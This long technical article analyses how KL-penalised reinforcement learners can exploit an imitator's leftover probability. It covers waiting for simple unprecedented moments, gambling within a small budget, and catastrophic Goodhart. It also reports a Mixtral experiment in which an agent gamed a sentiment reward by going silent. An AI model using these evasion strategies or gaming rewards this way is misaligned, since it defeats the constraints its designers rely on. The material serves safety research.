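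### Why near-maximal reward might be dangerous

The theorem holds for every computable U, including one that captures exactly what the designers want. With such a U, it would be good that the agent can reach almost the highest value with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The danger therefore depends on a separate premise, that the designers would reject the policies that score highest on the actual U.

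Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for this premise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a reward that covers only some of the things people care about. They give conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising this reward eventually makes people worse off without limit, because it takes resources from everything the reward leaves out. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues prove that in certain environments the best policies for most reward functions keep many options open, which they interpret as a tendency to gain power. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue from a list of assumptions that a sufficiently capable agent would try to take control of the process that delivers its reward.

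None of these results covers every reward function. Turner's theorem covers most of them, and a designer's choice might be one of the exceptions. His work also concerns optimal policies, and critics can fairly object that trained systems are seldom optimal. That objection has less force against the theorem of Cohen et al., which describes an agent that comes as close to the optimum as we like.

There is good practical evidence for the milder claim that high reward can come from unwanted behaviour, including the walking humanoids in the first section. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also start from the observation that reinforcement learners can earn high reward through new strategies that nobody intended. Getting from unwanted behaviour to catastrophe requires the theoretical arguments, which depend on how capable the agent is and how much of the world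 it can affect.

### The planner's running time and the constant d

The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. The planner's program can therefore be short even though its search might take longer than the age of the universe. Any imitator we could build has limited computation, so it could not include this planner among its hypotheses. It might include a cruder planner, and the theorem does not estimate how much harm that would do.

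Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure precisely. Even their formal agent uses a computable approximation of ξ as its base policy, and the constraint weakens to the level in the theorem only as the approximation improves and the agent has more time to search.

The constant d is another reason to be cautious about the figure of 130 bits. It includes the code for the planner and for the approximation of ξ, and this code could be very long on some universal computers. The theorem shows only that d is finite and does not depend on U or E.

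### Success by the agent's own model

V(π) is the score that the agent expects according to ξ, and the actual score may be lower. The situation is as new to the world model as it is to the base policy, and the world model also gives some weight to hypotheses under which the world changes once E has happened. If one of these predicts an enormous reward for setting off the fire alarm, the agent might set it off and gain nothing.

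The learning guarantee ensures that the agent's forecasts of what follows the actions it takes improve over time, provided a program can compute how the environment responds to actions. But its forecasts for actions it never tries can stay wrong indefinitely. The theorem therefore shows that the budget permits a policy that looks excellent to the agent, but not how that policy would turn out. This should give the designers little reassurance, since a failed plan can also do damage.

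### An imitator without an optimiser

Cohen and Hutter, two of the four researchers who proved the theorem, think that imitation alone is probably safe, although the proof might suggest otherwise because the imitator's hypotheses include a reward-seeking planner. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would pose a risk of human extinction. One of these is the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument", which they trace to David Krueger in 2019. As its name indicates, it relies on the idea that optimal behaviour is simple. The proof of the theorem also needs a version of this idea, because it requires the planner to have a short program.

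The two positions are compatible because a short program guarantees the planner only a minimum share of the imitator's weight. In the example, that minimum is 2^(−130), about 7 × 10^(−40). If the true share were close to this, an imitator that faced such a moment a billion times a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never carry out the plan. But an agent that maximises U can carry it out at the first opportunity, using at most 130 bits of its budget.

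## What an optimiser can do with the leftover probability

The 130 bits in that example cover everything the agent does after the unprecedented event. But the event may not happen until some time after the agent takes over, and the designers may have set the budget well below 130 bits. The agent can wait for the event, and it can gamble if the budget is too small.

### Waiting for a simple moment

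Waiting does not use up a KL budget. The divergence over a sequence of actions is an expected sum over steps, so we can split it wherever we like. For a switch at step t,

KL(whole life) = KL(steps before t) + expected KL(steps from t onwards).

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. An agent that draws its actions from ξ has zero divergence from it, so it can imitate until step t and still have its full budget, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Until then, the hypotheses that switch at step t keep their share of the weight.

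The moment can be unrelated to the agent's task. Suppose the agent takes over after 1,000,000 actions. After 48,576 more, the count reaches 1,048,576, or 2^20. On the assumptions used earlier for runs of zeros, that number has a complexity of 15 bits, the same as the allowance for K(E) in the 130-bit example. Every step count is new when it arrives, so the agent could switch 4,847 steps earlier, at step 1,043,729. But describing that number takes 29 bits, 14 more than describing 2^20.

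The agent gives up some reward while it waits. If its score adds up the rewards from ten million actions, imitating people for 48,576 of them lowers that score by at most about half a percent of the maximum. Cohen and colleagues propose the strategy only for tasks that don't require urgent action.

Designers could try to stop the agent from saving its budget by limiting the divergence of each action separately. This would block the sudden switch in the example, where each of the first 12 planned actions added about 10 bits of divergence. But it would also prevent the agent from departing far from the imitator on any single decision, even when that would be an improvement.

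### Gambling with a small budget

In the previous section's example, an agent whose penalty limit ruled out a full switch to the planner followed it with a probability of 10% and otherwise imitated. This incurred at most a tenth of the penalty for a full switch. The full penalty was about 90 nats, so a limit of 10 nats lets the agent carry out the whole plan one time in nine. These figures are only an illustration, since the 90 nats come from invented program lengths.

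The true cost of the gamble is slightly lower. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for a policy that copies another one except for a fraction α of the time, when it does one particular thing. If the copied policy does that thing with a very small probability q, the divergence is about

α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

With q = e⁻⁹⁰ and α = 1/9, this comes to 9.65 nats, and the full 10 nats would allow a probability of 11.5%.

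A smaller budget makes the plan less likely, but only roughly in proportion. To keep the probability at one in a million, the designers would need a budget of about 0.00008 nats for the agent's whole life, which would leave it almost no room to improve on the imitator. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents each have a budget of 10 nats and each independently carries out the plan with probability 1/9, the chance that at least one does so is 69%.

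The budget permits this gamble, but the agent may score higher by using the budget differently. Suppose that imitation scores 0.6 and the plan scores 1. If the agent follows the plan with probability one in nine and imitates otherwise, its expected score rises to 0.644. If it could reach 0.7 by doing its ordinary work better, within the same 10 nats, it would do that instead. The gamble is most attractive when the plan scores far higher than anything people do.

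### Whether more demonstrations help

A longer record of human behaviour removes some of the agent's opportunities. If people have received a form in Icelandic and dealt with it normally, the hypotheses that predicted a switch at that point have lost their weight. The agent then needs an event that is not in the record, and the simplest remaining one may take more bits to describe.

Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only events of the form "the history has reached step T". Such an event happens for the first time at step T, and its complexity is within a constant of K(T). So if s(t) is the complexity of the simplest number from t onwards, the simplest unprecedented event still to come has complexity at most s(t) plus a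 constant.

For the growth of s(t), Cohen and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin. A short argument by contradiction shows why it holds:

1. Take a computable function f with whole-number values that never decreases and has no upper limit. Suppose that s(t) is at least f(t) at infinitely many steps t.
2. Pick one of those steps, write n for f(t), and let T be the first step at which f exceeds n. T comes after t, so K(T) is at least s(t), and therefore at least n.
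3. The phrase "the first step at which f exceeds n" also describes T. A program based on it needs K(n) bits plus a constant, or roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n.
4. For large n, this is less than n, which contradicts step 2.

One computable function that grows very slowly is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm of t to get down to 1. It only reaches 5 when t is 2 to the power of 65,536, and s(t) eventually falls below even it.

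The simplest number still to come may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the proposition alone does not guarantee a low-complexity opportunity in time. Powers of two provide one soon enough, because the next power of two is never more than twice the current step. On the same assumptions as before, its complexity is 15 bits at 2 to the 20th, 17 bits at 2 to the 40th and 23 bits at 2 to the 1,000th. To raise that complexity from 15 to 23 bits by lengthening the record, designers would need more steps than the observable universe has atoms.

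Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still constantly encounter unprecedented road conditions. The comparison supports the claim that new situations keep arising. It is weaker evidence about their complexity, since a strange road scene may take many bits to describe, while the proof relies only on the step count. A system that works in short, separate episodes and sees only the current one would not have this opportunity, because every episode goes through the same step numbers. Other new events could still occur within an episode.

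### Two policies close to the same imitator

More data also brings the imitator's forecasts closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, but an agent that stays close to the imitator can still be far from the demonstrator, like the agent that shredded forms in the clerk example. Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that this can happen however small the imitator's error is. Suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, while the imitator and the agent use a coin that lands heads one time in a billion. The demonstrator's and the agent's divergences from the imitator are then practically zero, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

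KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For distances on a map, this rule means that two towns within a mile of the same church are within two miles of each other.

### Total variation distance

Since the trouble comes partly from how KL divergence behaves, designers might look for a different measure, such as total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It also obeys the triangle inequality.

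Total variation distance is much worse as a limit on an optimiser. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that an agent that maximises reward under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal by its own model. Suppose it had raised the probability of some other action. Moving a little of that probability to an optimal course of action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance from the base policy, so the original policy was not the best one within the limit.

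This holds even if the base policy is the demonstrator. With a total variation limit of 1/9, an agent can follow its favourite plan one time in nine, even though the demonstrator never would. A KL limit rules this out, because the divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an action the demonstrator never takes. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider KL divergence safer and attribute the problem to the imitator.

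### A cap on the probability ratio

A stricter approach caps how far an agent can raise any plan's probability above what a base policy gives it. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that ranks possible plans by expected reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities. The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

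A quantiliser never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy causes a crash one time in a million and q is one in a hundred, the quantiliser causes a crash at most one time in 10,000. Developers use a rough version of this with language models when they draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

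A cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,026, guarantees a KL divergence of at most 10 nats, so we can compare it directly with the gamble. If ξ gives the planner's whole sequence of actions a probability of e⁻⁹⁰, the cap limits the agent's probability of taking those actions to e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The KL limit of 10 nats allowed a probability of one in nine. The limits differ because KL divergence averages the log-ratio, so an agent can have an enormous ratio on one plan if it follows that plan only some of the time, whereas the cap applies to the ratio itself.

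The cap has to apply to the whole plan. If the designers instead let each action become 1.1 times as likely, the factors would multiply, and after 945 actions their product would exceed e⁹⁰.

A quantiliser also can't do much better than its base policy's best behaviour, because it is very unlikely to choose a plan that people would almost never think of, however good the plan is. *When to use quantilization* concludes that, under one set of assumptions, quantilising beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions do substantially better than typical ones.

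### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers have since 2024 proposed chi-squared divergence as a replacement for KL divergence. It is the average probability ratio under the agent's policy, minus 1:

χ²(π‖β) = E_π[π/β] − 1.

If a policy already makes an action far more likely than the base policy does, doubling the ratio of the two probabilities adds only 0.69 nats to the log-ratio, but it doubles the ratio that chi-squared divergence averages.

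*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies language models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons between answers. The model maximises its reward minus a penalty of λ times the divergence. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/λ) times as likely as it was before this training. A penalty that combines chi-squared and KL divergence reduces the limit to about 1 + R/λ. If λ is a tenth of R, the limits are about 22,026 and 11, ignoring constant factors.

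Huang and colleagues also give a statistical reason to prefer the chi-squared penalty. A learned reward is most accurate on the kind of answers in its training data, and chi-squared divergence measures how well that accuracy carries over to a new policy. By a standard inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the base policy. If the base error is 0.01 and χ² is 99, the new error is at most 0.1. KL divergence gives no comparable bound. Huang and colleagues add the penalty to direct preference optimisation, a common training method, by changing one line. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover well.

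Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply chi-squared divergence to the states that an agent reaches as well as to its actions. They assume that the measured reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. If the measured reward then rises by G standard deviations, they prove that the true reward rises by at least

(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is 0.375. If G were below 0.6, the formula would guarantee no improvement at all.

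Their experiments give modest support to chi-squared and stronger support to the other change, counting states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, an agent could stay close to the base policy's doses at each step and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The median true reward over five runs, in thousands, was:

| Method | True reward |
|---|---|
| No limit | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
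| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |

For a language model, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL divergence 16.81, but this gap was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states gave the best result. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

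All these limits apply to Rényi divergences, a family of measures that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to limit an optimiser. Rényi divergences of higher order put more weight on the largest probability ratios. The divergence approaches KL divergence as the order falls to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and equals the logarithm of the largest ratio at infinite order. The table shows the highest probability the agent could give the 90-nat plan with each limit set at 10 nats. The last column repeats the calculation for a single action that has probability 2⁻¹⁵ under the imitator, the second section's rough figure for a break after 2²⁰ zeros.

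| Limit of 10 nats on | Plan with probability e⁻⁹⁰ under ξ | Action with probability 2⁻¹⁵ under ξ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 11.5% | 97% |
| Chi-squared, as ln(1 + χ²) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 82% |
| Largest probability ratio | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 67% |

The stricter measures almost eliminate the long plan but do little to prevent the single action. Each limits the agent relative to ξ, and if ξ gives an unwanted action a probability of 1 in 33,000, multiplying that by 22,026 is enough to make the action likely. Designers could set a tighter limit, though that would allow less improvement, or change the imitator so that it gives such actions less probability.

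### A failure without any imitation error

A KL limit can also fail when the base policy is exactly the one the designers want. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of the true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected measured reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies can end up with no more true value than the base policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

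The proof uses another gamble. The agent raises the probability of an error above t from p, its value under the base policy, to c/t, and otherwise follows the base policy. Each such error adds more than t to the reward, so the expected reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) ln(1/p). If the errors are heavy-tailed, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

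The table works this out for c = 100, with an exponential tail (p = e⁻ᵗ) and a heavy one (p = 1/t³).

| t | Probability of an error above t | KL, exponential tail | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.7 nats | 1.7 nats | 10⁷ |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 nats | 0.003 nats | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 100 nats | 0.000005 nats | 10¹³ |

In this example, gaining an extra 100 points of reward with the exponential tail requires about 100 nats, whatever strategy the agent uses. With the heavy tail, the agent can gain the same reward with almost zero nats by aiming for rarer and larger errors.

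The theorem about unprecedented events does not depend on heavy tails. It assumes a score between 0 and 1, and a bounded score has no heavy tail. Bounding the reward would therefore prevent catastrophic Goodhart but would not change the imitator's leftover probability. A perfect imitator would have no leftover probability, but catastrophic Goodhart would still be possible. Bounding also has a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues explain with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of enormous losses.

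Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. Measurements of over-optimisation in language models, where the true quality falls as training continues, also suggest that it fails.

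They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model's probability for that text was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it does not rule out an exploit that requires less divergence.

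For heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues propose limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1. They prove that this also limits the gain in measured reward, provided that the tail shrinks at least as fast as an exponential of some power of t, such as e^(−√t). Their theorem does not cover the 1/t³ tail in the table, but a simpler argument shows that limiting chi-squared divergence limits the gain there too. The gain is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward. That standard deviation is 0.87 for this tail, so 100 extra points require a χ² of at least 13,000.

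In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, higher-order limits held down extreme rewards better than KL divergence did and kept the measured reward closer to a more trusted one. They had to create some of the heavy tails artificially, because common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The theorem limits only how far the measured reward can rise, so an agent could stay within that limit and still get all of its extra reward from errors.

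## A language model that learned to say nothing

Alongside the theorem, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with a real language model. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward that depended on how positive the student sounded. A KL budget limited how far the agent could depart from the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral; the base version was trained only to predict text. With the larger of two budgets, the agent learned to say nothing.

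### The conversation and its reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The transcript starts with a fixed opening, and the agent adds tokens whenever it is the teacher's turn. Mixtral writes the student's replies. A small classifier called DistilBERT rates how positive each reply is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent receives this rating as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

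An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Rewards add up over the episode, so the number of replies matters as well as their tone. Suppose, using invented token counts, that an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and always earns a perfect 1, while an exchange in which both sides say nothing takes 8 tokens. An episode then has room for 6 ordinary exchanges, worth 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16, so silence would earn more than perfect teaching.

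Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose a reward that plausibly correlates with good teaching while the teacher behaves normally, but that nobody would want an agent to maximise.

### How the network enforces the budget

Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence from the reward. Cohen and colleagues tried this first but could not find a penalty of the right size. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it far enough to prevent this, the agent never started to improve. They therefore gave the agent a budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats, and built the limit into the network itself. For each token, the system works as follows:

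1. The network reads the activations in Mixtral's last three layers, which summarise the transcript so far, and the fraction of the episode that remains.
2. It proposes a change to Mixtral's probabilities for the 32,000 possible tokens. It also chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to spend on this token.
3. The system mixes the proposed probabilities with Mixtral's own until the mixture has the chosen KL divergence from Mixtral.
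4. The agent draws a token from the mixture. The system then takes the log-ratio of the mixture's probability for that token to Mixtral's, and subtracts it from the budget.

At the start of training, the fraction is 1/16, so an agent with 20 nats aims to use 1.25 nats on its first token. Suppose Mixtral gives some token a probability of 0.1%, and the network's proposed policy chooses it with certainty. A mixture that gives the token a probability of about 26% has a divergence of about 1.25 nats. Drawing that token uses 5.6 nats of the agent's budget, while drawing any other token adds back 0.3 nats.

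Cohen and colleagues trained the agents for 6 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They raised the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had a final budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, leaving three agents at each budget.

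### Early spending, then cheap silence

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent uses much of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern in which neither side says anything. Mixtral then gives further empty turns a high probability, so continuing the pattern uses very little of the budget. The agent also switches from double to single spacing between turns, which makes room for more replies and likewise uses the budget only once.

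With a budget of 10 nats, the agent keeps the double spacing and cannot guarantee silence. It still uses almost all of that budget to steer the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

The model uses bits in the same pattern as in the 130-bit example, but silence takes far fewer bits than that invented plan, only about 29 (20 nats).

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, even though halving the average budget per token might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and a budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens both allow 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with 20 nats left more of its turns empty. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think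 about the total divergence instead of the average per token.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Teachers compared | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
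| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The intervals are about as wide as 300 pairs per comparison would give. They reflect the limited number of transcripts but not the differences between training runs, which three runs per budget are too few to measure well. The complexity scores are unsurprising, since one teacher's turns are mostly blank. The quality scores come from a single, rather weak model, though few people would disagree with its scores for a teacher who ignores the student.

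All the agents used the same base model, which Cohen and colleagues described in 2024 as nearly state-of-the-art, though newer models have since overtaken it. We can't tell from the theory whether a better model would raise or lower the penalty for silence. A better predictor might assign a higher probability to teachers answering their students, which would increase the penalty for the first empty turns. But it might also start predicting silence sooner, which would reduce the penalty for later ones.

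### One conversation in 22,000

The experiment measured how far the agents moved from Mixtral, but the worry in the earlier sections was about their distance from the people whom the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues reason that if an agent always behaves in a certain way and its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10 nats, Mixtral must behave that way in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

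This is a judgement of plausibility, not a count, and the figure of 22,000 applies only to an agent that is silent every time. The 10-nat agents had only moderate success. An agent that goes silent in half of its conversations can stay within 10 nats even if Mixtral goes silent in only one in about 2 billion. To show that such an agent is more than 10 nats from the people, we would have to know that silent teachers are rarer than that in the data.

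For an always-silent agent with 20 nats, the corresponding figure is one in 485 million. Web text may also include blank worksheets and badly copied scripts, in which a speaker's label has nothing after it. Mixtral still quite likely overestimates how often teachers say nothing, but the experiment does not prove it. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with a model whose training data is public and counting the silent teachers in that data.

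### Simple, but not because it is optimal

Cohen and colleagues take the experiment as evidence only that an imitator assigns some probability to behaviour that people would not show, especially simple behaviour, and that an optimiser can find this behaviour. The experiment does not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because of how they are defined.

The theorem about unprecedented events needs this claim because its planner must have a short program. Silence is probably close to optimal for the sentiment reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned no reward.

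The difference affects how much danger we should infer. Mixtral can assign a fairly high probability to silence without doing the same for an elaborate plan whose only short description is that it maximises reward. To predict such a plan, Mixtral would have to do something like the search for it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it does.

The agents also start moving towards silence in the first few turns of a conversation that begins normally, without waiting for anything unprecedented to happen. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

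### An explanation from repetition alone

When a phrase has already appeared several times in a row, language models often give a high probability to its appearing again. This tendency might explain why the model gave continued silence a high probability, even if it has no preference for short programs.

The pattern of spending doesn't settle the question, because a much cruder predictor would also produce it. Suppose a predictor only counts how many of the teacher's turns have been empty and applies Laplace's rule from the second section. The teacher falls silent after two ordinary answers.

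| Empty turns so far | Probability of another | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 40% | 1.4 nats |
| 5 | 67% | 4.0 nats |
| 10 | 79% | 5.7 nats |
| 30 | 91% | 8.6 nats |

Thirty empty turns add up to 8.6 nats, which is within the smaller budget, and the first five account for almost half of that. Doubling the turns to 60 adds only 2 nats, so this predictor also fits the finding that longer episodes do not restrain the agents.

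The two explanations overlap, since "the teacher will do the same as last time" is a simple hypothesis that a universal predictor includes. But if Mixtral's forecasts adapt only to repetition, an optimiser can reach only repetitive behaviour with a small penalty. A plan that requires a different action at every step would incur a large penalty throughout. Repetition also can't explain the probability of the first empty turn, because there is no earlier silence to copy.

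An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by rewarding a pattern that is simple but never repeats, such as a teacher making each answer one word longer than the last. If Mixtral responds only to repetition, the agent would keep incurring a penalty for this pattern. If Mixtral's predictions adapt to simple rules in general, the penalty per turn should soon fall.

Repetition probably also helps the agent through its effect on the student. Cohen and colleagues ran the student at a temperature of 0.05, which exaggerates the differences between Mixtral's probabilities. A token that is twice as likely as its only alternative becomes about a million times as likely. Once an empty reply is the most likely one, the simulated student is almost certain to give it, whereas a human student would probably ask what was wrong. Only the agent's own tokens count towards its budget, not the student's.

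### Whether trained networks resemble Solomonoff induction

Cohen and colleagues cite a broader reason to expect their theory to apply to neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that networks generalise well because they approximate the preference for short programs.

Some evidence for this comes from untrained networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights and recorded which function of true-or-false inputs it computed. Simple functions came up much more often than complicated ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which the researchers estimated with a standard compression method.

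Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, collect several possible reasons for such a preference. One is a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings produce functions that much narrower networks can also compute. A random search is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. They add that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and that it is not yet known whether the preference covers all short programs or how it affects practical training.

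Ebtekar and colleagues also propose measuring simplicity relative to the information that a predictor already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words are enough to identify it to someone who knows the play. If a trained language model works like this, an agent optimising against it could switch to many behaviours besides silence with little penalty. These would include any behaviour that the training data make easy to name, such as that of a well-known fictional villain, even if describing it from scratch would take many words.

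Other evidence comes from trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tests them with examples in their context that fit both a simpler rule and a more complex one. In one case, the simpler rule uses half of the input variables and the other uses all of them. The transformers' predictions follow the simpler rule, as a Bayesian predictor's would.

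But in this Bayesian explanation, both rules have the same prior weight. The simpler rule wins because the more flexible one spreads its probability over more possible data, and so gives less to the data that appear. The universal prior favours short programs before any data arrive. This initial preference matters most for an unprecedented event, because the data so far fit a hypothesis and its switching copies equally well.

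Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, disagree. They argue that the usual training only fits a model to the frequencies in its data, and that nothing in it weights programs by their length. They also note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that its substitute for the universal prior is already close to the real one.

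Zenil and colleagues support their view with tests of 26 language-model versions with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. The tests compare the models' predictions of sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 with those of the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which is similar to Laplace's rule and ignores program length. By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can't fall more than 3.32 bits behind it on any sequence. After 24 digits, every model was further behind than this on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

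These numbers do not show that the models differ from a universal predictor, because the universal prior allows a much larger shortfall than 3.32 bits. If the shortest program for the KT code takes 50 bits, ξ may fall up to 50 bits behind the code, and the median model fell behind by less than that.

The results for longer sequences are better evidence. Of six models the researchers followed for 256 digits, three levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits. The other three kept falling further behind, which ξ could not do indefinitely. One weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out the probability the models give to tokens other than the three digits, which was as high as 83% in one case. The three models that levelled off also put the most probability outside the digits.

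The tests showed no reliable effect of model size. Larger models seemed to behave more like a mixture weighted by program length in one family and less like one in another. Much of the trend in the first family disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit.

If a model lacks dominance, an optimiser may need a larger budget than the theorem suggests, because the proof relies on a minimum probability for every simple continuation. A model can lack dominance without ruling anything out, however. Zenil and colleagues found that all 26 models gave some probability to sequences that none of the 177,591 programs in their test could produce. They point out that any model not restricted to those programs must do so. Language models therefore have leftover probability, though it may not follow program length closely.

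Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to the comparison. For any computable predictor, we can find a universal computer and limits on its running time that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. We therefore can't tell which behaviours incur a small KL penalty just from the fact that a language model counts as such an approximation. Researchers have to measure the penalty for particular behaviours, as Cohen and colleagues did for silence.

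### Over-optimisation since 2023

Researchers had already seen language models score better on a learned reward while getting worse by a more trusted standard. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward to represent what people really wanted and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the base model's usual output. They then optimised the proxy, using the KL divergence from the base model to measure how far the optimisation had gone. Cohen and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the real reward rose and then fell along a roughly quadratic curve.

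The silent teacher example suggests that the fall happens partly because some simple, unusual behaviours score well on the proxy and require only a moderate divergence from the base model. An optimiser that finds one can lose real quality long before its divergence looks extreme.

The previous section's two other explanations, both from later studies, do not fit the teacher well. Kwa and colleagues analysed heavy-tailed errors, but each reply here scores between 0 and 1 and the length of the episode limits the number of replies, so there is no heavy tail. Huang and colleagues expect a learned reward to be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, but DistilBERT's rating of 0.5 for an empty reply is reasonable. The problem comes from adding up the ratings, which rewards the agent for making the exchanges shorter. Rewarding it with the average rating per reply would remove this incentive, though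 the agent might then find another shortcut.

The stricter limits from the previous section might not have stopped the silence either. If Mixtral says nothing in one conversation out of 22,026, a cap of e¹⁰ on the probability ratio still allows the agent to say nothing in every conversation.

### KL penalties in current training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and repeated in the abstract they published in 2025, that all current cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model. This is no longer true in general, because some reinforcement-learning recipes from 2025 and 2026 leave out the KL penalty. Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders cannot check how many still use one.

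Dropping the KL term does not prevent this kind of failure. The silent teacher shows that a KL limit can be too weak, and without one the agent would receive no penalty for departing from the base model.

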